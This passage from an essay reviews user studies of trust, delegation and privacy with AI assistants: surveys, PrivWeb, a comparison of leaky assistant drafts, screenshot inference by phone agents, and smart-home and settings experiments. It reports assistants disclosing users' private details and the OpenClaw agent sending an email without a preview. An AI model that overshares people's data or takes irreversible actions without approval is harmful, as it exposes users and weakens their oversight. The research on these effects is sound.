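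People wanted the most automation for travel (an average of 2.40) and the least for mental health (1.51). Their trust in an AI agent to complete a task averaged 3.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI working together.

Trust had the largest coefficient in the main statistical model of desired automation. Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, with the other measures held constant. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money, or wanted the AI to take the lead. They wanted less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling.

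Privacy concern was not independently associated with desired automation (coefficient 0.003, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). Even at the ends of that interval, moving from the lowest possible concern to the highest would change desired automation by less than 0.2 points. The association was also not significant in a second model that treated the answers as ordered categories.

Privacy concern may still affect delegation through trust. If worrying about their data makes people trust an agent less, and lower trust makes them want less automation, a model that holds trust constant will not count this as an effect of concern. The model also removes average differences between areas of life, but those averages suggest that concern explains at most part of why people want more automation in some areas than in others. Concern was equally high for mental health and personal finance, at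 3.32 out of 5, yet people wanted considerably more automation for finance (2.07).

Among people willing to pay something for a one-time service, those who were more concerned would pay more, by about 8% for each additional point of concern. They may have been thinking of a service that protects their data better, or the tasks people value most may be those that involve private information.

The trust result is also less informative than it looks. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people trusted an agent "to complete the task", which is close to asking whether they would let it do so. The question doesn't separate confidence in the agent's competence from confidence that it will handle data properly. People may also have based their trust ratings on how much they wanted the help. Because the model combines differences between people with differences between tasks, it can't show what would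 happen if one person's trust increased. The respondents were also fairly enthusiastic about AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude.

Those who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. The researchers conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps some control. One respondent wanted to approve appointments before the AI confirmed them. But people explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the usable answers. They asked the AI to help or advise in 66% and to do the task itself in 48%, sometimes asking for both. More people might well want approval if an interviewer raised it.

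### Trust and sharing data

Trust seems to be less strongly related to whether people give an assistant personal data than to whether they let it do a task. Niu, Mazhar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, surveyed 1,034 users of text-based generative AI in China in January 2025 and asked whether they would disclose personal information to these systems, for instance to get a more personalised service.

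The intention to disclose had a correlation of 0.54 with trust and −0.73 with privacy concern. But people with more trust also tended to have less concern (a correlation of −0.55), so much of what trust could predict overlapped with concern. In the researchers' full model, an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an increase of only 0.095 standard deviations in the intention to disclose, while the same increase in concern went with a decrease of 0.541.

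Based on the published correlations, privacy concern alone accounts for about 54% of the variation in disclosure intentions, and adding trust raises this to about 56%. Because trust and concern overlap, a company that already knew how concerned its users were would learn little more about their willingness to disclose by also asking about trust.

The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. The four statements about trust were about whether generative AI is believable, credible, trustworthy and accurate. Someone can believe a chatbot's answers and still distrust how the company handles their data. The statements about concern were all about personal information, and one of them, about thinking twice before providing it, is almost the opposite of an intention to disclose.

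The two surveys seem to disagree about which factor matters, perhaps because in each one the better predictor measured nearly the same thing as the outcome. In the US survey, people's trust in an agent to complete a task predicted whether they wanted it to do the task. In the Chinese survey, people's concern about giving out personal information predicted whether they would give it out. The surveys also differ in country, sample and statistical method, so comparing them can't establish why they disagree.

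In the Chinese survey, people who saw generative AI as more autonomous tended to trust it more and worry less, but in the experiment, giving an assistant full autonomy did not significantly increase trust. One reason may be that one of the survey's statements about autonomy described the AI as capable and efficient, so a high score partly meant that people thought the AI was good at its work. Developers who make assistants more independent because of the survey may therefore not gain the trust they expect.

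### What people say their trust rests on

People often judge an agent by whether it completes the task. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested PrivWeb, an add-on for agents that operate websites. It uses a model on the user's computer to find personal information on a web page and hide it from the agent. For the most sensitive types, such as financial details, it pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. One participant said of trusting the agent, "If it performs well, I trust it. If it performs poorly, I don't."

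The 14 participants compared PrivWeb with two other versions: one that notified them about private information but gave them no control, and one that provided neither notifications nor control. Trust differed significantly between the versions (p = 0.030). Perceived control (p = 0.06), general user experience (p = 0.10) and willingness to use the tool (p = 0.50) did not, but such a small study could have missed real differences. In the interviews, 13 of the 14 said they would prefer PrivWeb for their own use.

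The researchers compared the versions on seven such ratings. The difference in trust (p = 0.030) would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests, though the differences in the three ratings of privacy protection would. The evidence that people thought PrivWeb protected them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trusted it more.

The interviews help explain why control might matter for trust. Several participants said they felt safer because they could refuse access. One participant felt less safe when notices came without that option, and said it was "almost better not to tell me anything at all". Participants also rated this notice-only version as significantly more frustrating than PrivWeb. An assistant that only reports what it is about to share may therefore make people uneasy without letting them do anything about it.

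People who haven't used an assistant can't judge its performance, so they tend to ask who provides it. In Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, 11 experts and 26 potential users discussed an imaginary assistant that would make privacy decisions for them. All five focus groups strongly distrusted large technology companies as providers. The users also doubted small companies, because a larger one might buy them, and charities, because they depend on their funders. Participants considered public bodies more trustworthy, but some feared that a government could use the assistant for surveillance. Some users ended up favouring a commercial provider under strict European oversight, because they thought only a company would have the money and motivation to keep improving the product.

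Participants also cared about where the assistant gets its information. They generally agreed that it should rely mainly on preferences that users set in advance, but were divided on whether it should learn from their behaviour. In the smart home survey, people's earlier decisions predicted their choices much better than their general attitudes did. Learning from behaviour may therefore make an assistant more accurate, but also make some people less willing to accept it.

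Many of the groups' conditions for trust concerned checking the assistant or holding somebody responsible. They wanted explanations of its decisions, regular reports on what it had shared, and a way to take legal action if it caused harm. They said users would have to trust a company blindly if it kept its code secret. These lists of reasons are useful, but they don't show how common each reason is. Xu and colleagues recruited the users at a Dutch law faculty, where people probably think about regulation more than most.

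Some people trust AI because they don't trust themselves to be careful enough. In Xu and Li (2026), *From Fragmentation to Integration*, 116 people in the US assessed storyboards of nine imaginary AI tools for managing privacy. The three most popular tools dealt with information people had already shared, for example by deleting old data at regular intervals. The researchers report that people trusted AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. One participant hoped that a tool for managing posts would "minimize human errors", and another hoped it would stop them from sharing a post with the wrong audience.

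But these comments were about tools that the storyboards showed solving the problem without mistakes, which makes their accuracy easy to trust. For example, one storyboard shows a tool that updates old sharing settings, and it ends with the user fully aware of everything he has shared. Even so, some participants worried that an AI summary of a privacy policy would leave out important words, or that a hacker who broke into a central tool would get everything. One insisted that such a tool must be independent of any company.

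The group chat experiment gives some support to people's doubts about themselves. The detector caught 84% of the messages that revealed a secret, while only 63% of participants with full personalisation said they had seen anything sensitive at all. But another AI model had written those messages, so general trust in AI's accuracy is perhaps reasonable when AI checks messages but too much when it drafts them.

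### Does trust follow good privacy decisions?

People in the experiment trusted the assistant less when it used their secrets. Among those who approved every message, trust was almost a full point lower on a seven-point scale. The mediation analysis also links lower trust to noticing sensitive information in the messages. Trust should fall in this way, but that depends on people noticing, and 37% of those whose secrets appeared did not.

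Trust is a poorer indicator of how well the assistant protected people's secrets. The table compares the three groups of 50 people whose assistant had full access.

| Autonomy | Noticed something sensitive | Noticed and removed at least one item | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 30 | 0 |
| Risk-contingent | 34 | 28 | +0.49 |
| Full | 29 | Could not edit | −0.09 |

People with risk-contingent autonomy trusted the assistant more than people who approved every message, but there was no sign that their secrets were safer. Slightly fewer of them removed a secret, and the detector missed 24 revealing messages in their group, affecting 21 people, which the assistant sent without asking. The researchers say that risk-contingent autonomy helped people notice leaks, but the difference, 34 people against 31, could easily be chance.

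Trust was also nearly the same with no autonomy and with full autonomy, although people could stop a disclosure only when the assistant had no autonomy. The similarity is understandable because people rated their trust in the assistant, which wrote equally indiscreet messages in both groups, and those who removed a secret may have given themselves the credit. But it means that a company can't use trust ratings to find out how much data its product has exposed.

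Trust may also fall when protection fails. Among people with full personalisation, those for whom the detector missed a secret trusted the assistant 0.58 points less than the others, but they were no more likely to report seeing something sensitive. The lower trust could instead be a reaction to the number of secrets revealed, because an assistant that revealed more gave the detector more chances to miss one.

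When people can't see how an assistant handles their data, they may judge it by what they can see. The PrivWeb participant who based trust on task performance was judging competence, which is weak evidence of discretion. An agent could book the right flight and still give the airline information the booking didn't require. PrivWeb's detection model had an average accuracy of 75% in the technical evaluation, so users had reason to check its work. They could click on anything it had missed to hide it from the agent, but they rarely, if ever, did. Zhang and colleagues suggest in one place that the existing controls were enough, and in another that constant monitoring took too much effort and people assumed the agent needed the data. If the second explanation is right, people were relying on the tool without judging its decisions, and greater trust could make them check an assistant's drafts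 even less.

To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to vary task success and privacy separately. Each assistant would either complete the task or fail, and either keep the participant's secret or reveal it, with all four combinations tested. Participants would then rate their trust in the assistant's competence and in its handling of their data. If task success raised trust in data handling even among participants whose secrets had been revealed, they would be judging the assistant's discretion by its competence.

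## Do people notice when an assistant shares too much?

In the group chat experiment, more than a third of the people whose assistant revealed their secrets reported seeing nothing sensitive. They had several messages to follow, and might have noticed more with a single message and time to read it. Participants in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) had that chance, yet 48% preferred an assistant's message to their own or liked both, although the assistant's contained more private information. Most of this group later rated disclosing some of that information as harmful. Many had probably overlooked it, but some may have noticed it and accepted it in exchange for a better message.

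### A choice between two drafts

The researchers recruited 300 US adults through Prolific and assigned each person one of six situations, such as replying to a mother who asks about work or posting on Facebook about a trip. Participants read invented background material and wrote the message themselves. They then learned about an imaginary assistant that could look up the same material, write the message and send it. They rated their trust in it, read its draft, and explained whether they preferred their own, preferred the assistant's or thought both looked good, and why. The survey had not mentioned privacy up to this point.

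The researchers listed the sensitive details in the assistant's draft only after this, and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one. For each detail, they named the kind of information, the recipient and whose privacy was at stake. In the reply to the mother, for example, the assistant had written that the company was expanding into emerging markets and that the user had been analysing financial projections. Of the 50 people in this situation, 54% rated the first detail harmful to disclose and 64% the second.

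Participant 137 in the paper preferred the assistant's draft and did not recognise that it leaked anything. When the researchers separately pointed to the leaked information and asked about harm, the same participant rated disclosing it very harmful.

### How the researchers counted harmful disclosure

Each participant's own ratings decided what counted as harmful. For every message, the researchers calculated

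harmful disclosure = harmful details in the message ÷ all listed details the person rated harmful

where "harmful" means at least "somewhat harmful" on a seven-point scale. If somebody rated nothing harmful, the result was zero. As an invented example, suppose someone considers it harmful to post their flight, their hotel and the name on the booking. If their own post mentions only the flight, it scores one third. The assistant's post mentions all three and scores 100%. Every one of the assistant's drafts contained all the listed details, so it would also score 100% for participant 137.

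Participants' own drafts averaged 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the average if everyone sent the draft they had chosen. It rose to 38.4% if only people who strictly preferred the assistant's draft sent it, and to 55.0% if people who had answered "both look good" sent it too. The researchers emphasise the higher figure because an assistant would normally send its own draft unless the user objected. If people who liked both drafts picked one at random, the average would be 46.7%.

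The published averages also imply that at least 118 of the 144 people who accepted the assistant's draft later rated some of its contents harmful. Across all 300 people, the share of information disclosed, out of what each person considered harmful, rose by an average of 39.3 points. Since one person's share can rise by at most 100 points, an average rise that large requires an increase for at least 118 people.

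The increase is large, but its size depends partly on the study's design. Participants had to choose between whole drafts and could not edit the assistant's, even to delete one sentence they disliked, as they could in an ordinary email program. Their own drafts may also have been discreet because they were short. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so leaving out a detail such as the hotel's name saved typing as well as protecting privacy.

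The harm ratings may also be too high. Showing people a list of details and asking "how harmful?" implies that some of the details are harmful, so some people may have rated a detail harmful that would not otherwise have bothered them.

The ratings may also miss harm to other people. In one situation, the user is a therapist who posts on Facebook about a patient's recovery. Half of the participants considered it harmful to reveal that the patient had been sober for 180 days, and fewer objected to the other three details about him. When a participant saw no harm in any of the details, the study counted no harmful disclosure, although the patient might well have considered the post harmful.

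### Who noticed, and who chose well for other reasons

The current version of the paper sorts participants into six patterns of behaviour. Only one group, 28.3% of participants, both chose the less revealing draft and gave privacy reasons for it. An earlier version sorted the same 300 people into the four groups shown in the table, and this group, the "privacy advocates", was the same size. Trust is the median on a seven-point scale. The last column gives the share of people who mentioned privacy when asked what worried them about leaving steps to the assistant. Participants answered both questions before seeing the assistant's draft and again after rating the harm.

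| Group | Share | Preferred draft | Trust, before and after | Privacy worries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy advocates | 28.3% | Their own, for privacy reasons | 5, then 2 | 21.2%, then 57.7% |
| Humanity proponents | 25.0% | Mostly their own, often as more personal | 5, then 4 | 20.0%, then 38.7% |
| AI optimists | 37.0% | The assistant's, or both | 6, then 5 | 7.2%, then 23.4% |
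| Privacy paradox | 9.7% | Mixed | 5, then 5 | 17.2%, then 20.7% |

The 85 privacy advocates reviewed the draft as human overseers are supposed to. One called it "too excessive for sharing with the public". All of them rated at least one listed detail as harmful, and 29 also marked details that the researchers had not listed.

About 83% of the humanity proponents also preferred their own draft. When explaining their choice, 45% of the group said their draft was more personal or natural, and only 8% mentioned privacy. They might therefore come to prefer an assistant that learned to imitate their tone, even if it leaked just as much. But 45% of the group saw no harm in any of the details, so we can't conclude that all of them missed something that mattered to them.

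Among the AI optimists, 51% praised the amount of detail in the assistant's draft and 37% praised its writing. Some of that detail was presumably the private information, which they may have thought belonged in the message. People in the permission study similarly shared most of the unneeded data that they mistook for necessary. People in the smallest group had included everything they later rated harmful in their own drafts, so by the researchers' measure the assistant's draft disclosed no more than theirs.

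Of the 156 people who preferred their own draft, only 85 were privacy advocates. Most of the other 71 made the more private choice for reasons unrelated to privacy. Counting how many people reject a revealing draft would therefore overstate how many noticed that it shared too much.

The groups are a convenient description rather than fixed types of people. The researchers used a program that groups people with similar answers, and the number of groups depends on its settings. When they raised the minimum group size from 10 people to 30, the number of groups fell from nine to four, and two of the six published patterns disappeared. The program also used people's answers about trust to form the groups, so it isn't surprising that the groups differ in trust.

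The loss of trust is also harder to interpret because participants rated their trust again only after the researchers had pointed out each sensitive detail. Privacy advocates probably lost some trust when they read the draft, since they criticised it unprompted, but the study can't show how much of the drop came before the questions about harm.

### Willingness to delegate after a failure

After learning that an assistant had revealed too much, the privacy advocates and humanity proponents became less comfortable with delegating. Comfort did not change significantly among the AI optimists and the privacy paradox group, who together made up nearly half of the participants. This held for all four ways of dividing the work in the study, from an assistant that only looks things up to one that also writes and sends the message.

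With only 29 people in the privacy paradox group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change. The 111 AI optimists provide stronger evidence. Right after seeing the leaked details one by one, they trusted the assistant slightly less but were about as willing as before to let it help. Some may have considered the leak harmless or an isolated mistake. Others may have counted on checking the assistant's drafts, since this group was most comfortable with sending the message themselves.

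Almost 64% of participants said they would rather review a draft than let the assistant send it automatically. But they had all just reviewed a draft, and nearly half had accepted one that leaked private information. Reviewing a draft helps people stop a disclosure only if they read it with privacy in mind, and most participants seem to have read for tone and content.

### Would today's assistants do better?

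Zhang and colleagues posted their study in November 2024 and last revised it in October 2025. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Claude Sonnet and the small open model Zephyr, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. The researchers chose situations in which the draft contained every sensitive detail on their list. The 55% therefore applies only to cases where the assistant has already leaked all of those details, and isn't an estimate of how much an assistant discloses in everyday use, in 2024 or now.

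By a rough calculation, an assistant would increase harmful disclosure overall if it leaked in more than about 18% of its messages. People who accept a draft with nothing harmful in it disclose less than they would have on their own, so harmless drafts offset some leaks. If all 144 people who accepted the leaking draft had rated something in it harmful, they would account for 48 of the 55 percentage points, leaving 7 for everyone else. For an assistant that leaks everything in a share p of its messages and nothing in the rest, average harmful disclosure would then be 7 + 48p, which equals the 15.7% in people's own drafts when p is about 18%. The threshold would be lower if fewer than 144 had rated something harmful. The calculation assumes that people accept harmless drafts just as often, which may be wrong if they liked the leaking ones for their detail.

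The way people read drafts may have changed less than the models have. Participants liked the assistant's messages because they were detailed and well written, and newer models write better, so people might now accept even more of them. But only 17 of the 300 participants had used an AI agent before, and people who use one every day may have learned what to look for or may have stopped reading its drafts closely.

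Agents that use websites also disclose information that never appears in a draft. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes how outside services can learn about a user from each search, form, click and page visit. It distinguishes explicit from implicit disclosure, and disclosure through content from disclosure through behaviour. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment might open several pages about one illness and then fill in a form that doesn't mention it. A user who checked only the form wouldn't see that the page visits could reveal the illness.

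### When people are told what to look for

In another study, people knew from the start that they were looking for exposed data. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that operate a phone by sending screenshots to a model on a company's servers. The company could receive anything on the screen, such as a notification or the icons of installed apps. The benchmark mainly tests how much personal information models can extract from such screenshots, but 16 people also judged how risky the exposure looked.

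Each participant read an invented user's profile and looked through the screenshots from one agent session, then did the same for a second user. In one of the two sessions, the researchers had blurred private information that the task didn't need. The instructions asked participants to focus on privacy exposure visible on the screen. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each type of information might be exposed, and gave an overall rating.

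Participants rated 13 of the 16 unblurred sessions as high-risk, but only 5 of the 16 blurred ones. The average rating across all questions was 3.70 for unblurred sessions and 2.78 for blurred ones (p = 0.003), so participants were evidently not just agreeing with every statement about risk. However, the blurring itself may have reassured them, because they could see that something had been hidden.

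If blurring reassured participants, it may have reassured them too much. Cen and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the strongest model they tested, could still reconstruct 47.2% of the attributes in the user's profile after blurring, down from 69.5% without it. Participants nevertheless considered most of the blurred sessions fairly safe.

The difference between the 13 out of 16 and the 28.3% who rejected the leaking draft for privacy reasons does not show that people notice almost everything once they are told to look. Agreeing that information "may be exposed" is much easier than finding a problem and naming it without a prompt. The participants had also read the user's profile beforehand, so they knew what private information to expect, and no group watched the same sessions without the instruction.

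The oversight study offers a better comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. Based on the figures for the four groups, about 100 of the 300 participants mentioned privacy when explaining their choice of draft. When asked about specific details, at least 201 rated one or more harmful, counting only the detail in each situation that the most people rated harmful. Directing people's attention therefore roughly doubled the number who saw a problem, though some of the increase may come from the suggestive wording.

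Paying attention also helps only with what people can see. In 32% of the cases where participants rated a type of information as low or neutral risk, the models inferred it correctly. This happened most with attributes such as interests and occupation, which a model can piece together from several harmless-looking screens. Looking at the screen for longer would probably not have helped in these cases, since no single screenshot contained the answer. The 32% includes people who were merely unsure, and these ratings were more often right than wrong, since the models did not infer the attribute in the other 68% of cases.

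### Satisfied without knowing, or knowingly satisfied

The oversight study did not ask participants how satisfied they were, but their choices suggest what they would have said. Participant 137 would presumably have rated the assistant's draft well right after choosing it, but might have rated the same draft much worse after answering the questions about harm. A company that collects ratings only immediately after each task would miss that change, so a high average could mean either that its assistant is discreet or that users haven't noticed what it shares.

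Some satisfied users do understand what is being shared, though. They may think a disclosure somewhat harmful but accept a small loss of privacy for a warm, detailed message. Zhang and colleagues found participants who described this trade-off. Some had put privacy first in their own draft but favoured usefulness once they saw the assistant's. About eight of the AI optimists mentioned privacy when explaining their choice and still accepted the assistant's draft.

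More people may have made the same trade-off without writing it down. People who explain a choice in a sentence or two usually give only their main reason, so not mentioning privacy doesn't prove that they overlooked it. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study saw the private details highlighted and still accepted some of the most revealing messages, which supports this objection.

In the group chat experiment, almost everyone who noticed something sensitive while approving messages removed at least one item, which supports the opposite view. The secrets were their own and they could edit the messages, so they had less need to make a knowing trade-off. People in the oversight study had less reason to object, because the data was invented and they couldn't edit anything.

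A memory test could help separate the two explanations. Straight after the choice, before any mention of privacy, researchers could show people a list of details and ask which ones were in the assistant's message. The list would include some details that were not in the message, to catch guessing. People who failed to recognise the leaked detail could hardly have weighed it against the quality of the message. Those who recognised it had at least read it, though they may not have thought about the harm.

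An experiment that randomly assigned participants to see the private details highlighted would be more conclusive. Half would see the highlighted draft and half the plain one, and everyone could edit the message before rating their satisfaction. If 48% accepted the plain draft unchanged and 45% accepted the highlighted one, most acceptance would be deliberate, and the satisfaction ratings could mostly be trusted. If only 15% accepted the highlighted draft, most people who were satisfied with the plain one would have been satisfied because they hadn't noticed the private details. The highlighting should be neutral and also mark some harmless details, because a red warning could deter people from a disclosure they would otherwise have knowingly accepted.

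## When are people satisfied with a privacy choice made for them?

People can know what an assistant did, think it did the job well, and still wish it had asked first. In a small study from July 2026, students objected when an agent sent an email without showing it to them, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Older studies of privacy settings suggest that people feel safer when they can change a choice, even if they never change it. The evidence is mixed on whether people are more satisfied when a choice fits them better.

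Researchers have seldom asked people directly how satisfied they are with a privacy choice an assistant made for them. They have instead asked how comfortable people are with their settings, whether a recommendation seems appropriate, or whether a device is worth the loss of privacy. An assistant could do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

### Regret after a successful task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They did five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

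| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check whether an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more in the email task than in any other. They also trusted it significantly less in that task than in three of the other four. OpenClaw had sent the email without a preview. When the researchers asked what was most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned the lack of a preview, and 18 said they wanted one.

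Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. Whether an action was authorised is separate from whether it turned out well. A user may like an excellent email and still object that the agent sent it without asking, while a user who approved a clumsy email may be unhappy with the result but can't complain that the agent overstepped.

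The students had, however, authorised the email in the ordinary sense, since their task was to have the agent draft and send it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should wait for a review, because there might have been context to add or leave out. Robb made a similar assumption about his standing permission. Users may treat an instruction to send as permission only to prepare the message. But the student's reason also suggests that part of the regret was about the email itself, since a preview lets users improve the text as well as approve it.

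The email also had the lowest success rating, 0.6 points below the next lowest, so regret was strongest where students were least happy with the result. We can't tell from averages how many students liked the email but regretted that it had been sent. The schedule is a clearer example, because eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file without warning them, even though the average success rating was 4.30. But students had little desire for the agent to ask first in this task, so a short notice might have been enough.

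The researchers inferred regret from the students' written answers about the most confusing or risky part of each task, not from ratings on a scale. Even a satisfied student might criticise something when asked for the most confusing or risky part. The 4.65 figure is better evidence because the students answered the same question about every task.

Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted to the email because it was irreversible and reached another person, rather than because a lot was at stake. They designed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet it was the one where students felt the least need to approve what OpenClaw did. But OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. If it had submitted the assignment itself, students might have reacted as they did to the email. The researchers acknowledge that the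 two tasks differ in several ways. They also note that the fixed order could have influenced the ratings, and that students were partly reacting to this version of OpenClaw, which shows no preview.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of authorisation. The agent would send the same email for every participant, but only half would see it first, and nobody could edit it. Participants would then rate the email and the agent's conduct separately. In the group chat experiment, people who could only watch the assistant trusted it about as much as people who approved every message, so people who strongly want to give approval may not always trust an assistant less when they can't.

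Despite the regret, none of the 20 students ruled out using OpenClaw. Eighteen considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. On average, the students agreed fairly strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use such an agent in future with the right safeguards.

### Confirmed expectations

The students may have objected because they expected the agent to stop before sending. According to expectation-confirmation theory, people are satisfied with a product and keep using it if it meets their expectations. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to devices such as smart speakers and TVs. Nobody in its two studies had delegated a privacy decision to an assistant, but the studies examine how people react when they find out what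 a device has been sharing.

Khatun and colleagues defined satisfaction as a judgment that the benefits of using the devices can offset the risks of disclosing information. This is narrower than being pleased with a device but broader than approving of a particular disclosure. Someone could be satisfied with a smart speaker in this sense and still object to any advertising company receiving its data.

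In the field study, people installed IoT Inspector, a program that shows which companies the devices in a home communicate with. They took one survey beforehand and another after at least five minutes with the program's report, and 35 people completed both. In the online experiment, 132 US adults saw what they believed was a live analysis of their own device. The researchers had made up the report and randomly showed people either a little advertising traffic or about ten times as much. They told participants the truth afterwards.

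The researchers analysed both studies with a path model, a set of regressions in which one measure predicts the next. The table shows the main coefficients.

| Link in the model | Field study (35 people) | Online experiment (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior trust → expectations confirmed | 0.885 | 0.469 |
| Expectations confirmed → satisfaction | 0.409 | 0.443 |
| Satisfaction → intention to keep using the devices | 0.395 | 0.546 |
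| Satisfaction → wish to block communications | −1.263 | 0.140 (not significant) |
| Concern about data collection → wish to block | Not in the final model | 0.409 |

In both studies, people whose expectations were confirmed tended to be more satisfied, and satisfied people tended to want to keep their devices. But satisfaction predicted whether people wanted to block communications only in the field study. In the larger sample, concern about data collection predicted it instead. The same could happen with an assistant, so a user who rates it highly may still want to stop some of the sharing.

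The field study's coefficients need some caution. The paper labels them as standardised (expressed in standard deviations), but a coefficient of −1.263 would then imply that the model explained about 160% of the variation in the wish to block, which is impossible. The figure may be in other units, such as the number of communications people wanted to block, so its direction is more informative than its size.

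Khatun and colleagues treat this study's results as exploratory for two reasons. Only 35 of the 152 people who completed the first survey finished the second. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their first answers, but they may have differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. The researchers also used just one question for each concept, to keep the surveys short for unpaid volunteers, so they couldn't check whether the answers were reliable.

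The question about confirmation also doesn't distinguish good expectations from bad ones. After seeing the report, 28 of the 35 people agreed at least somewhat that most of their expectations had been confirmed, but only 11 had agreed beforehand that their devices kept their best interests in mind. At least 17 people therefore had their expectations confirmed without having trusted the devices, and some of them had presumably expected to be treated badly. In the second study, the researchers dropped this question because it fitted poorly with the others on the scale, which were mostly about whether the devices put the person's interests first.

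Written answers from the online experiment support the same conclusion. About 60% of people in each group said the report matched their expectations, but 15 of them explained that they saw data sharing as routine or unavoidable. One wrote that all smart devices "are using and abusing our data". A company could meet such expectations without handling people's data well.

The researchers randomised only the amount of advertising traffic, and it had no significant effect on satisfaction (p = 0.137). The links between confirmation of expectations, satisfaction and continued use are only correlations. For research on assistants, the most useful lesson is probably to ask people beforehand what they expect the assistant to do and, separately, what they want it to do. Someone who expects an assistant to overshare could see that expectation confirmed and still dislike the result.

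### Explanations that reduce satisfaction

An assistant could try to prevent disappointment by explaining its choices. In the app permission study, after reading the model's reasons, participants sided with it in 49% of the cases where it had contradicted them. But an older study by the information scientists Bart Knijnenburg and Alfred Kobsa suggests that explanations can also reduce trust and satisfaction. Knijnenburg's project page, *Privacy decision-making*, describes their test of justifications, short messages that give people a reason to disclose personal data. A justification may explain how a system will use the data, promise better recommendations, or mention how many other users have disclosed theirs. Participants found the messages helpful, but the messages lowered their trust, their satisfaction and the amount they disclosed.

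Knijnenburg offers two possible reasons for the lower satisfaction. Some messages inevitably predicted that disclosure would bring little benefit, which may have disappointed people. The messages may also have made people think about privacy when they otherwise wouldn't have. If so, the less satisfied users may have been better informed, since people can also be satisfied because they haven't noticed what an assistant shares. Either way, asking users whether an explanation was helpful is a poor test of whether it makes them more satisfied.

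The two studies also used explanations for different purposes. In the permission study, participants saw reasons for a decision the model had already made, and more than half of the disputed decisions were to deny access. In the other study, the justifications were meant to get people to give up data. People may be more suspicious of a system that argues for getting their data than of one that argues for protecting it.

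### The option to make exceptions

*Increasing Sharing Tendency Without Reducing Satisfaction* (Knijnenburg and Kobsa, 2014) reports an experiment on how the design of privacy settings affects people's feelings about a social network. In the study, 387 US adults imagined joining a network called Mundo. They entered the names of up to 50 people they knew, sorted them into categories such as family and colleagues, and chose which of eight kinds of personal information to share with each category. The researchers randomly varied the default settings, the number and order of the categories, and whether participants could make exceptions for individual contacts.

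Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were with Mundo, how easy the settings were to use, and how much they feared sharing too much ("perceived over-sharing threat"). The satisfaction rating covered the whole network, not just the privacy choices, and included whether participants would use Mundo and recommend it to others.

People shared more when Mundo shared everything by default than when it kept everything private. Sharing by default also increased perceived threat, but only among people who couldn't make exceptions. Of the 200 people who could, 173 made none, so just having the option seems to have reassured them.

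Whether threat went together with lower satisfaction depended on the person. Knijnenburg and Kobsa split participants into those with high and low concern about privacy towards other people. Their model estimates a direct link between threat and satisfaction, and an indirect one, in which people who feel threatened find the settings harder to use and are less satisfied for that reason. The indirect link comes to −0.830 × 0.506 = −0.420, and adding the direct link gives the total:

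- high concern: −0.154 − 0.420 = −0.574
- low concern: 0.305 − 0.420 = −0.115 (not significant)

A formula with a single weight for risk, such as Gumusel's, would not capture this difference. The defaults and exceptions were randomised, so their effects on threat are causal, but the links from threat to satisfaction are correlational.

The researchers also tried a "smart" default, which shared an item with a category if at least 70% of participants in an earlier study had done so. It fitted people's wishes much better than the alternatives, with the median participant changing 25 settings, compared with 91 when everything was shared and 257 when everything was private. But people didn't find the smart default easier to use, and it didn't reduce perceived threat compared with the all-private default. Each participant saw only one version, so they couldn't know how much work it had saved them.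 Users of a well-tuned assistant may also be unable to tell how much it helps, because they never see the bad decisions it avoided.

A company could read the paper as advice on how to get people to share more without complaints. Participants may have been satisfied because the settings suited them, and the researchers suggest that the categories were accurate enough to make exceptions unnecessary. But people who share more by default and feel safe because of a control they never use could be satisfied without being better protected.

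### Tailored recommendations

*Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (Minkus and Memon, 2014) directly compared tailored settings with generic ones, using MyPrivacy, a web application the researchers built to recommend Facebook privacy settings. Users answered seven questions about age, ethnicity, concern about online privacy and neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. The application then found the 18 most similar people among 382 Facebook users who weren't highly dissatisfied with their own settings, and recommended the average of those 18 people's settings.

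In the test, 102 people received these tailored recommendations. Another 97 answered the same questions but all got the settings that were most popular in an earlier survey. Both versions looked like personal recommendations.

| Opinion of the recommendations | Tailored | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for me | 84% | 73% |
| Private | 70% | 56% |
| I am likely to use them | 59% | 47% |
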